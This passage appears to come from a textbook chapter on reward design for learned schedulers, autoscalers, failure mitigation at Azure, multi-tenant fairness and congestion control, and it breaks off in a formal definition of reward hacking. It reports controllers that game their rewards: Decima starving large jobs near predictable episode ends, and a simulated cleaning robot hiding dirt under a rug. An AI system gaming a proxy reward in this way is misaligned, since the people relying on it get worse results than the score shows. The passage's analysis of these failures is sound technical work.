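The arithmetic is simplest in job scheduling, where a cluster receives jobs of different lengths and a scheduler decides which waiting jobs to start. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) trained a scheduler called DeepRM to minimise average slowdown. If job $j$ needs $T_j$ steps of running time and leaves the system $C_j$ steps after it arrives, its slowdown is $S_j = C_j / T_j$. A job that needs 10 steps and leaves 30 steps after it arrives has a slowdown of 3.

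Nobody knows a job's slowdown until it finishes, which may be long after the decision that delayed it. DeepRM's reward therefore charges for the delay in instalments:

$$r_t = -\sum_{j \in J_t} \frac{1}{T_j}$$

where $J_t$ is the set of jobs waiting or running at step $t$. The job of length 10 adds −0.1 to each of 30 rewards, or −3 in total, which is minus its slowdown. The same holds for every job, so

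$$\sum_t r_t = -\sum_t \sum_{j \in J_t} \frac{1}{T_j} = -\sum_j \frac{C_j}{T_j} = -\sum_j S_j$$

The middle step adds the same terms job by job instead of time step by time step. The scheduler cannot affect how many jobs arrive, so the policy with the smallest total slowdown also has the smallest average. The sum is exact only if the discount factor is 1.

If the operator cares about average completion time, the penalty becomes 1 per job per step. Mao and colleagues trained a version of DeepRM on each reward. They compared both versions with hand-written rules in a simulation where jobs arrived 30% faster than the cluster could process them.

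| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, trained for slowdown | **2.81** | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained for completion time | 4.16 | **15.08** |
| Best hand-written rule | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

Each version did best on the measure it was trained for. The one trained for slowdown had a worse completion time than either rule in the table, so an operator who trains for the wrong average may be better off using a rule.

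The slowdown reward penalizes one extra step of waiting for a job of length 1 as much as 15 extra steps for a job of length 15. Short jobs were also four times as common as long ones. In 23% of the steps in a run at 110% load, DeepRM held back a job that would have fitted. The job was almost always a long one, and holding it back left room for short jobs that hadn't arrived yet. Short jobs finished much sooner than under the best rule, but long jobs finished later.

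Whoever submitted the long jobs would object, but average slowdown doesn't reflect how unevenly the delays are spread. Two jobs with slowdowns of 1 and 5 have the same average as two jobs with slowdowns of 3. A different per-step penalty can account for this unevenness. If a job that has already been in the system for $a$ steps incurs a penalty of $2a + 1$ at the next step, its penalties add up to $C_j^2$, the square of its total time in the system. One job that stays 30 steps then incurs a penalty of 900, while three jobs that stay 10 steps each incur 300 in total. The controller would need to observe each job's age.

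### Jobs that never run

DeepRM's training episodes ended only when every job had finished, so the scheduler always paid in full for a job it had postponed. A real cluster never empties. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) presents Decima, a scheduler for the data-processing system Spark that handles a continuous stream. Decima acts at irregular moments, such as when a job arrives or a machine becomes free, so its reward includes the time since the last action:

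$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\, J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the number of jobs in the system between the two actions. Three jobs present for five seconds give −15. Dividing the total penalty by the elapsed time gives the average number of jobs in the system, $L$. Little's law, a standard result about queues, connects this with the average time a job spends in the system, $W$:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which jobs arrive. The scheduler can't change that rate, so it lowers the average completion time by keeping fewer jobs in the system. In one test a job arrived every 45 seconds on average. Decima's mean completion time was 65 seconds, against 91 for the best hand-tuned rule, which corresponds to about 1.5 jobs in the system instead of 2. (Khilji and colleagues could not reconstruct Decima's headline comparison from its released code.)

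Little's law describes the long run, but training episodes have to end. When every episode ended at a predictable time, Decima learned to postpone large jobs until the end, because it wasn't penalised for jobs left over. With 60 seconds left, a job that needs another 90 seconds incurs a penalty of 60 whether it runs or waits, so giving it machine time doesn't improve the reward. In continuous operation, this policy starved some jobs indefinitely. Decima's developers fixed the problem by drawing the length of each episode at random from an exponential distribution. The expected time remaining is then the same however long an episode has lasted, so the controller can't predict the end and postpone large jobs until then.

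Training on batches, where all the jobs arrive at the start, caused a similar problem. Postponing large jobs works for a batch because the short ones eventually run out, but in a continuous stream short jobs keep arriving and the large ones can starve. Above 65% load, the batch-trained version did worse than the best hand-tuned rule. The reward was the same in all these cases, and the starvation came from the way training sampled time.

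### How far ahead a discounted controller looks

A random ending works like a discount factor. If an episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, a reward $k$ steps ahead arrives with probability $0.99^k$, which is also the weight that a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ gives it. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so engineers call 100 steps the effective horizon, which is 25 minutes if each step lasts 15 seconds.

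| Time until the reward | Steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | 240 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 day | 5,760 | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.32 |
| 30 days | 172,800 | below 10⁻⁷⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

An outage a day away therefore counts for almost nothing at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is harmless if the controller can still prevent the outage in the last half hour, for example by deleting old log files from a disk that is filling up, but not if prevention has to start early. Suppose a disk will fail in a day and take the shop down for an hour, at a penalty of 1 per step. Copying the data elsewhere takes 12 hours and slows the service enough to incur a penalty of 0.05. At the last moment when the copy could start and still finish in time, the discounted penalty for the whole outage is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the best policy under this reward never starts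 it.

With discounting, DeepRM's rewards also no longer add up exactly to the negative of total job slowdown. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a job of length 10 that stays for 30 steps contributes −2.6 instead of −3, measured from its arrival. If it stays for 300 steps, it contributes −9.5 instead of −30. If it never runs, it contributes −10, so the penalty for starving a job is barely higher than for a very long delay.

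The horizon depends on the length of a step as well as on $\gamma$. *Learning to Remember* also uses 0.99, but its steps last 60 seconds, so its autoscaler has a horizon of about 100 minutes. An engineer who shortens the steps from 15 seconds to 5 and leaves $\gamma$ alone cuts the horizon from 25 minutes to about 8. Keeping the horizon at 25 minutes would require a $\gamma$ of 0.9967.

Setting $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the return noisy, because it then includes thousands of later rewards that vary mostly with traffic and not with the action being evaluated. Decima's developers reduced this noise by replaying the same sequence of job arrivals in several training runs and comparing only those runs with each other. Above 75% load, this halved the average completion time. The method requires a simulator, because a live system can't repeat the same arrivals.

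Decima also does not discount future rewards. At each step, its training procedure subtracts a long-run moving average from the reward, so that the algorithm maximises the average reward per step. A monthly outage then counts in full no matter when in the month it happens, though the algorithm still has to work out which earlier action caused the outage.

### Why availability is hard to encode

A 99.9% availability target allows 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Total downtime is the sum of the downtime in each step, so a per-step reward can track it. If the reward is −1 for each 15-second step when the service is down and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted return for the month is minus the number of down steps. The target allows 172 of them.

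A sum of this kind can't express whether the shop has met its target. If the shop has used 40 of its 43 minutes by the tenth day, the controller should be far more cautious than if the shop has used none. To do that, it must observe how much of the allowance and how many days are left, and none of the autoscalers described so far observes either. A single reward at the end of the month would express the target exactly, but the controller would get only one piece of feedback for 172,800 steps.

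Failures are also too rare to learn from. Suppose 1% of servers fail in a given month and a precaution cuts that to 0.75%. By the usual statistical standards, an engineer would need about 22,000 server-months with the precaution and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. With twenty servers, collecting that much data would take about 180 years. A simulator can produce failures faster, but the controller then learns whatever the simulator's designers assumed about how machines fail.

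The harm can also appear long after the decision. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where customers rent virtual machines (VMs) that share physical machines called nodes. One evening in March, monitoring estimated a 70% chance that a node then hosting 16 VMs would fail. Nobody acted on the estimate, and 31 hours later the node crashed and took 17 VMs offline. More than an hour passed before Azure recreated them elsewhere.

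### Narya: learning to avert failures at Azure

Azure's response was Narya, which Microsoft has run in production since June 2019. It predicts which nodes will fail and learns what to do about them. Its actions include blocking new VMs from the node, moving the existing ones to other nodes while they run, restarting the node's operating system without losing the VMs, and doing nothing.

Narya doesn't optimise availability. Its objective is the annual interruption rate, the number of interruptions per 100 VMs per year:

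$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{VM interruptions}}{\text{total VM lifetime in days}} \times 365 \times 100$$

Five interruptions among 1,000 VMs in 30 days give a rate of 6.1. A VM that goes down ten times for 30 seconds each loses five minutes, so it has better availability than a VM that goes down once for 40 minutes, but its interruption rate is ten times higher. Levy and colleagues chose the rate because long outages had become rare at Azure, and because a database may need minutes to recover from an interruption of seconds. Customers had also told them that frequent interruptions could be more annoying than a single longer one. The rate counts a five-second interruption the same as a five-hour one, so it is a poor fit for an operator with frequent long outages.

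Narya's reward for an action is the negative of the number of VM interruptions during an observation window, counted on the original node and on the nodes that received its VMs. If the count left out the receiving nodes, Narya could score well by moving every VM from a doubtful machine to a worse one. The window starts when Narya chooses the action, not when the action begins, so interruptions that happen while a slow action is getting started count against it.

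Narya's cost function doesn't include spare capacity. A blocked node can't take new customers, but this loss isn't visible at the level of one node, so the designers limited how many nodes Narya can block in a cluster at the same time. As in the cooling trials, the limit takes the place of a penalty that nobody could quantify.

This design avoids the long chain of discounted steps. Narya makes one decision per predicted failure, waits, and attributes all the interruptions in the window to that decision. This is a bandit problem, in which the learner chooses among options with unknown rewards and a choice doesn't affect the options available next time. Narya first compares actions in A/B tests, which assign actions to nodes at random. It can then switch to Thompson sampling, which picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. Results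 lose weight as they age and count for almost nothing after three months, because the hardware and software keep changing.

Prediction also makes failures less rare in the learner's data, because that data comes from the nodes Narya flags. About 79% of those nodes turn out to have the suspected fault. But Narya catches only about half of the failures it is meant to predict, and the rest never reach the learner.

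Even so, learning is slow, with an observation window of 10 to 30 days. A version that counted only interruptions on the day an action was completed improved results by 7.1%, against 8.5% for the version that waited. Waiting helped because some harm takes weeks to appear and early interruptions may have nothing to do with the action. The median A/B test took about a month to reach a conclusion. The longest took 140 days and concerned a disk error that nearly always preceded a failure. Moving the VMs seemed to make little difference at first, since many nodes failed too quickly, but the eventual saving for that type of error was about 28%.

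A single event can also distort data this sparse. On one day in April 2020, cascading failures caused 106 interruptions on one node in a group where Narya took no action. Narya limits the effect of such events by not using the bandit's recommendation until there are enough observations, and by trying every permitted action at least occasionally.

In March 2020, across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an estimated 26% compared with the fixed rules Azure had been using. That estimate extrapolates from the tested groups to the whole fleet. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%. Some of the gain came from intervening less. For one type of storage error, the old rule eventually forced the remaining VMs off the node, which interrupted them. Returning the node to service instead halved the interruptions from that error.

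Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their cost function doesn't cover every problem customers experience, so they also monitor support tickets, and people still review the experiments.

Later work at Microsoft extended the approach. *NENYA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies reinforcement learning to the databases behind Microsoft 365 and takes into account that precautions cost money and slow the service. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe a successor to Narya that has run since 2024. It adds contextual bandits, which choose each action based on the node's circumstances. They report that the new system cut reboots by over 36% more. It also covers more kinds of failure and speeds up repairs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better learning.

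### Percentiles, windows and late readings

Adding up the downtime in each step gives the total downtime, but averaging each step's 99th-percentile latency doesn't generally give the 99th percentile for the whole period. Suppose a service answers 9,900 requests in one step, each in 100 ms, and 100 requests in the next, each in 1,000 ms. The 99th percentiles of the two steps are 100 and 1,000 ms, which average 550 ms. Over both steps together, exactly 99% of requests finished within 100 ms, so the true 99th percentile is 100 ms. One more slow request would raise it to 1,000 ms.

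Rewarding a controller for each step's p99 latency sets a different goal from rewarding it for the month's p99 latency. The per-step reward gives a step at 3 a.m. the same weight as a step at noon, however many requests each contains. At 200 requests a minute, a 15-second step contains 50 requests, so its p99 is the latency of the slowest one. Mao and colleagues list tail performance among the measures that are hard to optimise in any principled way.

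The number of slow requests does add up. A target of 99% within 200 ms means that

$$\sum_t \left(\text{slow}_t - 0.01 \times \text{total}_t\right) \le 0$$

where $\text{slow}_t$ counts the requests in step $t$ that took longer than 200 ms. An operator can use this sum as a limit, or penalise slow requests directly. Like any step reward, either version ignores how slow the slow requests are, and the operator has to choose the 200 ms in advance.

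Many designers use the average response time of each step instead. *Learning to Remember* does this in its reward, although its evaluation emphasises the 90th percentile. If 89 requests take 20 ms and 11 take 250 ms, the average is about 45 ms, which is within the 50 ms limit and earns a positive reward, even though the 90th percentile is 250 ms. Using the average worked reasonably well in the paper, where the trained controller cut 90th-percentile latency by about two-thirds compared with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler. It would work less well for a service with a few very slow requests among many fast ones.

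The period over which a monitoring system calculates a metric also changes the reward. If p95 covers the last five minutes, each 15-second step affects 20 successive readings. Suppose every request in one step is slow and all the others are fast. If that step carried slightly more than a twentieth of the traffic in the window, p95 stays over the limit until the step leaves the window, so the controller can receive 20 penalties for 15 seconds of slow requests. With slightly less traffic in that step, it receives none. Most of the 20 penalties also arrive after the controller has fixed the problem, so the learning algorithm may attribute them to the fix.

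Delayed readings have a similar effect. If a controller adds two replicas and the next reading still shows the earlier overload, the reward makes a good action look useless. Khilji and colleagues delayed readings by ten seconds, based on Google's cluster telemetry. A simple threshold rule then swung between its minimum and maximum number of replicas. A controller built like the Kubernetes autoscaler stayed steady, largely because of its five-minute wait.

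*Challenges in Designing Robust RL-Based Autoscalers* (Asadi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists delayed and unreliable metrics among three reasons operators rarely use learned autoscalers in production. Because of the delay, the latest readings don't reveal the current state, so the problem is no longer a proper Markov decision process. One remedy is to give the controller a short history of readings and its own recent actions. *Learning to Remember* supplies the last eight observations, which include the settings the controller chose. Engineers who train on stored logs can also use timestamps to match each measurement to the moment it describes.

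### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

When the reward that matters comes late, designers often add smaller rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. For example, an autoscaler might get a bonus for adding replicas before a sale. The controller may then learn to maximize the bonus instead of achieving the goal.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of hint that avoids this. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, states their theorem and applies it to a simulated cleaning robot. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state looks, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

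$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Whatever potential the designer picks, the best policy stays the same. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a run that starts in $s_0$, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, which leaves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k F(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = -\phi(s_0)$$

No action can change where the run started, so every policy gets the same total from the hints. (This assumes that the potentials are bounded and the run never ends. If episodes end, the designer should set the potential of the final state to zero, or the controller can gain by finishing in a state that merely looks promising.)

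For an autoscaler, suppose the potential is 0.1 per replica and $\gamma = 0.99$. Going from four replicas to six immediately adds 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194 to the reward, and going back to four subtracts 0.204. The discounted total for both steps is −0.00796. Staying at four for two steps adds −0.004 each time, which gives the same discounted total. The hint favours neither course, so the decision depends on the original reward.

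Giving a controller a bonus of 0.2 for adding two replicas, without deducting anything for removing them, changes the goal. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, two extra replicas reduce the reward by only 0.02 per step, so the controller could increase its total reward by repeatedly adding and removing them.

Even a hint that is harder to exploit can change the goal. *Learning to Remember* considers penalising any gap between the service's capacity and a short-term forecast of demand, but leaves the penalty out because it isn't based on a potential and would have discouraged the spare capacity that a service needs while demand is climbing. The controller instead receives the forecast as an observation, which leaves the reward unchanged. The trained controller still matched capacity to the forecast more closely than KEDA, a common event-driven autoscaler for Kubernetes. By the paper's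 measure, its average squared gap was 0.17 on one cluster and 0.18 on the other, against 0.30 for KEDA.

The theorem preserves the goal set by the designer's reward, including any faults in it. Osei's robot got hints for moving towards dirt, but its main reward came from a sensor that couldn't distinguish clean floor from dirt under a rug. The robot learned to cover dirt and never delivered any to the bin.

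The same applies to a horizon that is too short. A failure prediction is a natural choice of potential for availability, since it measures danger before anything breaks. For the Azure node with 16 VMs and a 70% chance of failing, the potential could be minus the expected number of interruptions, −11.2. Moving the VMs to safety raises it to zero and earns 11.2 at once. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a controller that does nothing earns 0.112 at every step for as long as the prediction stands, and over the 31 hours before the crash that also adds up to 11.2 after discounting. At 15 seconds a step, the crash is too far away to affect the decision. The potential would help a controller with a longer horizon learn sooner to move the VMs, but at 0.99 the best policy still leaves them where they are if moving them carries any penalty.

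## Whose goals does the reward count?

A company that owns all the jobs in a cluster may be happy for a scheduler to hold back long ones so that short ones finish sooner. When the jobs belong to different customers, the same policy makes customers with long jobs wait longer so that others can wait less.

Most shared systems serve several groups with different interests, and whoever writes the reward decides how much each group counts. A cloud provider wants to fill its machines, because an idle server earns nothing. An online shop that rents those machines wants fast pages and a low bill. The shop's visitors also want fast pages, but they never see the bill.

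The unit a reward is measured in often determines whose goals count most, without anyone noticing. Narya, Azure's system for preventing failures, minimises interruptions per virtual machine, so a customer with 1,000 machines counts a thousand times as much as a customer with one.

### What adding up utilities assumes

The usual method is to give each party a utility function and maximise the sum, as the arbiter in IBM's Unity did for its applications. If utility is measured in money, the sum favours a bank over a charity, because the bank can pay more to save ten milliseconds even if the charity's users suffer more from the delay. The method also relies on tenants (customers sharing the system) to report their utility honestly, although each may gain by exaggerating. And it treats 100 units of utility for one tenant and none for another as equal to 50 units each.

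These assumptions are fairly harmless for a single owner. A company that runs two of its own applications collects the revenue from both, so it has little reason to care which one earned it. When the applications belong to different customers, a sum is easier to defend if each customer's gains and losses even out over time, or if the winners compensate the losers.

Network engineers often deal with unequal gains by bending each tenant's utility before adding. The standard choice is the α-fair family,

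$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{with } U(x) = \ln x \text{ at } \alpha = 1$$

where $x$ is the service a tenant receives and $\alpha \ge 0$ sets how quickly extra service loses value. (Subtracting the constant $1/(1-\alpha)$ doesn't change which division is best, and the remainder approaches $\ln x$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1.)

Suppose two tenants share 12 servers. A server handles 300 requests a second for tenant A but only 100 for tenant B, whose requests need more work. If A gets $a$ servers and B gets $b$, the operator maximises $U(300a) + U(100b)$. For any $\alpha$ above zero, setting the derivative to zero gives

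$$\frac{b}{a} = 3^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

| α | Servers for A / B | A's requests per second | B's requests per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 / 0 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 6 / 6 | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 4.4 / 7.6 | 1,318 | 761 | 2,079 |
| Very large | 3 / 9 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

At α = 0 the rule maximizes the tenants' total service, so B gets nothing because every server does more work for A. At α = 1, known as proportional fairness, only percentage changes matter. Since $\ln(300a) = \ln 300 + \ln a$, A's greater efficiency doesn't affect the division. Measuring A's service in thousands of requests wouldn't change it either, so the logarithm removes much of the need for a common scale. As α grows, the rule approaches max-min fairness, which raises the worst-off tenant's service as far as possible. In this example, max-min fairness halves the total service compared with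 α = 0.

An operator can examine the trade-off each value of α implies, though no calculation can determine which value is right. For example, when α moves from 1 to max-min fairness, A loses 900 requests a second and B gains 300.

The operator must also choose the period that $x$ covers. If A gets every server on odd days and B on even days, their monthly totals may look fair, but a reward that takes the logarithm of each day's service will penalize every day heavily because one tenant gets nothing. A curve applied to the monthly total allows this alternation but, as with a monthly downtime allowance, the controller must then observe how much each tenant has received so far that month.

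### Users and institutions on a science grid

A research group in France built a scheduler with that kind of memory for EGEE, a computing grid with 41,000 processors at 240 sites in 45 countries. Institutions contributed the machines, and agreements between them entitled each scientific community to a share of the total. The scientists mainly wanted their jobs to start soon.

Perez, Germain-Renaud and colleagues (2009), in *Responsive Elastic Computing*, combine the two goals in one reward:

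$$R = \lambda W + (1-\lambda) F$$

$$W = \frac{\text{run time}}{\text{run time} + \text{waiting time}}, \qquad F = 1 - \frac{\max_k (w_k - S_k)^+}{\max_k w_k}$$

$W$ measures responsiveness. A five-minute wait gives a five-minute job a score of 0.5 and a ten-hour job a score of 0.99. $F$ measures fairness and depends only on the largest shortfall among the communities. Here $w_k$ is community $k$'s target share, $S_k$ is the share it has received so far, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

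That shortfall is measured in percentage points of the whole grid, which gives small communities little protection. Suppose the targets are 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. If the second community receives 15% and no other community falls short, the fairness score is 1 − 0.05/0.7 = 0.93. The score is also 0.93 if one of the 5% communities receives nothing instead.

The group had tested an earlier version with those four targets in *Utility-based Reinforcement Learning for Reactive Grids* (Perez, Germain-Renaud and colleagues, 2008). That version used the same fairness term but a different user utility, which fell quickly after a deadline for interactive jobs and slowly for batch jobs. The simulation sent 6,000 artificial jobs to 50 processors at 99% load. When a fifth of the jobs were interactive, meaning shorter than 15 minutes, the learned scheduler cut their average wait to 108 seconds, from 923 under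 first come, first served. The average wait for batch jobs fell almost as much, from 825 seconds to 103. Fairness ended at about 0.97, or 3% below the ideal, slightly worse than under first come, first served. By the formula, a community with a 5% share could have lost two-fifths of it at that score.

Perez and colleagues then set targets of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, while the communities still submitted work in the old proportions. Two of them submitted only 5% of the work each, so no scheduler could give them 20%, and the best possible fairness score was 0.625. Both schedulers came close to that. A low fairness score may therefore mean only that a community didn't use its full share.

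On a real trace of 6,000 jobs from one EGEE site in May 2006, the learned scheduler cut the median wait from the site scheduler's 531 seconds to 352 for interactive jobs and from 3,214 to 200 for batch jobs, with fairness scores within 0.01 of the site's. A companion paper, *Grid Differentiated Services* (Germain-Renaud, Perez and colleagues, 2008), used nearly the same trace but counted only jobs under 200 seconds as interactive and measured waiting as a multiple of run time. By that measure the learned scheduler did much worse for interactive jobs, with waits averaging 36.4 times the run time, against 18.7 for the site's scheduler. Germain-Renaud and colleagues attribute this to a long learning period, after which the learned scheduler consistently beat the site's. The people whose jobs arrived early still bore the delays caused by that learning, and the reward has no term for how evenly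 such delays are spread.

The 2009 study used a longer trace with about 9,500 jobs. With equal weights and rough estimates of run time, the average wait for interactive jobs fell from 2,756 seconds to 1,087. Removing fairness from the reward (λ = 1) changed average responsiveness for these jobs only from 0.864 to 0.867. Perez and colleagues suggest that because every community submitted both short and long jobs, serving them all from a single queue produced fairness as a side effect. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the experiment barely tested the trade-off the reward was designed to control.

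In a second version they replaced fairness with processor utilisation, which matters to whoever pays for the machines, and let the controller change the size of the pool. The average interactive wait fell further, to 458 seconds. Utilisation settled near 50%, against 70% for the fixed pool, so the owners paid for much of the users' gain, although the pool did shrink in quiet periods.

### Why tenants exaggerate

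The grid scheduler relied on users to label each job interactive or batch, but users may well have an incentive to mislabel their jobs. Perez and colleagues argue instead that users have a strong interest in labelling them correctly. When run times were unknown, the scheduler estimated each job's run time as the median for its label, which was about three minutes for interactive jobs and over four hours for batch jobs. Waiting lowers $W$ faster for short jobs, so a user who marked a ten-hour job as interactive would probably see it start sooner. The experiments couldn't reveal this because the researchers assigned the labels themselves from the actual run times. EGEE's existing service for urgent jobs limited run time to 15 minutes, which makes the false label useless for a ten-hour job.

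Tenants can gain by exaggerating when allocation follows reported utility. Suppose one free server is worth 50 units to tenant A and 80 to tenant B. If both report truthfully, an arbiter that maximises the reported total gives the server to B. If A reports 500 instead, A gets the server, and the system loses 30 units of real value. B then has a reason to report 5,000, and soon the arbiter can't use the reports to work out who values the server more.

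The best lie for a tenant depends on the fairness rule. Under max-min fairness, tenant A in the 12-server example can get six servers instead of three by understating its efficiency and claiming that a server handles only 100 of its requests a second. At α = 1, multiplying reported throughput by a constant doesn't change the allocation, though A can still misreport the shape of its utility curve.

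Payments can remove the incentive to lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each tenant pays the loss its presence causes the others. If B is honest, it wins the server and pays 50, the value A has lost, for a net gain of 30. If A lies to win, it pays 80 for something worth 50 to it. The mechanism requires tenants to know what a server is worth to them and to care about the payment. Departments of one company spending an internal budget may not meet these conditions. Tenants can also defeat the mechanism by colluding.

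Under other rules, each tenant reports only how many servers it wants. Suppose three tenants claim 2, 5 and 9 of the 12 servers. The operator raises all three allocations together and stops each one at its claim, which gives 2, 5 and 5. The third tenant would still get 5 if it claimed 90. The first could get 4 by claiming more, but it has no use for them. No tenant gains by exaggerating, as long as spare servers are worthless to it. But the rule doesn't account for how badly each tenant needs its next server, which is the information that made utility functions attractive.

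### When every tenant has its own controller

So far one controller has divided the system, but many learned autoscalers each manage a single application, and several of them may run on the same machines. A processor divides its time among programs in proportion to the "shares" each one holds. Suppose two programs hold 512 shares each, and one controller raises its program to 768, which should give it 60% of the processor. If the other controller raises its own program to 1,024 at the same time, the first program's portion falls from 50% to 43%. The first controller's learning algorithm then has evidence that requesting more processor time makes things worse.

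In *SIMPPO*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a serverless platform, where customers upload small functions and the provider decides each function's resources. They trained one controller for each of 12 functions in isolation and then ran all 12 together. The 99th-percentile response times were 2.2 to 4.8 times as long as when each function ran alone. Training the controllers together, each on its own reward, didn't solve the problem. The controller they show in detail received 56% less reward than it had alone, and its behaviour never settled because the other controllers kept changing theirs.

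SIMPPO gives every controller the average of all the controllers' rewards. During training, it also gives each one a summary of what the others are doing, such as their total resource limits and average performance. With 27 functions on the platform, 99th-percentile response times were at most 9.2% longer than in isolation. Because SIMPPO changes both the reward and the information, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

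The shared reward still reflects somebody's priorities. Leaving out a penalty for illegal or erratic actions, each function contributes

$$0.3 \times \text{SLO score} + 0.35 \times \text{CPU use} + 0.35 \times \text{memory use}$$

The SLO score is 1 when the function meets its target, and otherwise the target divided by the actual response time. Customers care about this score, while the provider cares mainly about the other two terms, which measure resource use and have 70% of the weight. A response time of twice the target lowers the reward by 0.15, and raising both kinds of resource use by about 21 percentage points offsets that loss.

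Customers define their own targets on such platforms, so they could also exaggerate here. Suppose a function responds in 100 ms, which is fast enough for its owner. If the owner claims to need 60 ms, the SLO score drops to 0.6, and the controllers can raise it to 0.75 by cutting the response time to 80 ms. Exaggerating too much backfires, because with a target of 1 ms the same improvement raises the score by only 0.0025, which hardly makes the function worth speeding up. Qiu and colleagues set the targets themselves, based on each function's performance in isolation.

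Averaging rewards makes the effect of any one function's actions harder to detect as the group grows. With 110 functions, an action that improves one function's own reward by 0.1 raises the shared reward by less than 0.001, and the learning algorithm has to distinguish that from the effects of everything else that changed. Training still converged at that size. Adding functions later is a more practical problem. Adding five to the original twelve lowered the average reward by 17%, and the controllers needed more than an hour of training to recover.

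Newer work mostly keeps a common objective. Fang and Gao (2025), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Elastic Cloud Resource Scaling*, coordinate several scaling controllers through a shared estimate of future value and report fewer SLA violations than existing methods, including in a scenario with several tenants. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives all its job-dispatching controllers one reward for short queues and low energy use. It multiplies the energy term by 20 to make the two penalties similar in size, but users and the owner might not agree to that balance. Conflicts can also arise within one operator's system. *MAS-H2* (2026) observes that learned autoscalers for replicas and for the machines underneath them usually work without coordination, and proposes a fixed hierarchy of controllers instead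 of a reward that covers both.

### Senders who share a network link

On the internet, nobody can give every controller the same reward. Each sender runs its own congestion control, the program that decides how fast to transmit. Aurora, a learned version from 2019, maximises

$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss}$$

for its own traffic. When Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran several Aurora senders on one 80-megabit link, the first left the others practically no bandwidth.

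Their own controller, Astraea, trains 2 to 5 senders together on a joint reward that subtracts a penalty for unequal throughput. They measure the result with Jain's index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

which is 1 when all $n$ senders get the same throughput and $1/n$ when one takes everything. Astraea averaged 0.991 with identical senders. The reward itself uses the standard deviation of the senders' throughputs divided by their total, because Jain's index is too flat near equality. Going from a 50/50 split to 60/40 lowers the index by only 0.04, but it raises the penalty measure from 0 to 0.10.

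Astraea needs the joint reward only during training, because afterwards each sender acts on its own measurements alone. However, it still needs competing senders to behave as they did in training. Liao and colleagues advise against letting each machine continue learning separately, since the controllers could come to behave differently and share the network unfairly.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (2025) reports a Jain fairness index close to 1 on three network layouts, but all the applications in that test had the same objective. A video call that needs low delay and a backup that needs high throughput may not share a link as evenly.

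In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) penalised one Aurora sender for exceeding its estimated fair share and ran it against an unmodified one. This was a student project with a simple simulator and one training run per setting, so the figures are only suggestive. As the penalty's weight rose from 0.5 to 2, Jain's index improved from 0.81 to 0.88. At a weight of 5 it fell to 0.64, with the penalised sender getting 3.1 megabits a second and the other 0.4. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the penalised sender had learned to take bandwidth in the opening seconds, when it had the link to itself. None of the penalised versions was fairer than two unmodified Auroras, which scored 0.90. That score is far better than in the Astraea tests, possibly because heavy random losses in training had made these senders compete less aggressively.

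Making one Aurora sender four times as sensitive to lost data reduced its throughput advantage over CUBIC, a widely used hand-written controller, from 9.5 times to 5.2 times, as intended. But when the modified sender competed with an unmodified Aurora, it got 1.3 megabits a second and the unmodified one got 2.2. A company that controls every sender in its own data centre can accept that, because the bandwidth stays in the company. On a public network, an operator that adopts the fairer reward alone loses speed to competitors.

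## What happens when the controller optimises a reward that is not quite right?

An operator who wants satisfied visitors might reward a controller for low response times, because faster responses usually mean more satisfied visitors. But if the controller can also refuse requests, it can lower response times by serving fewer people. In this kind of failure, called reward hacking, the controller increases the proxy reward, which is the one the operator wrote down, but does worse at what the operator wants.

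Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the controller's possible policies include a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

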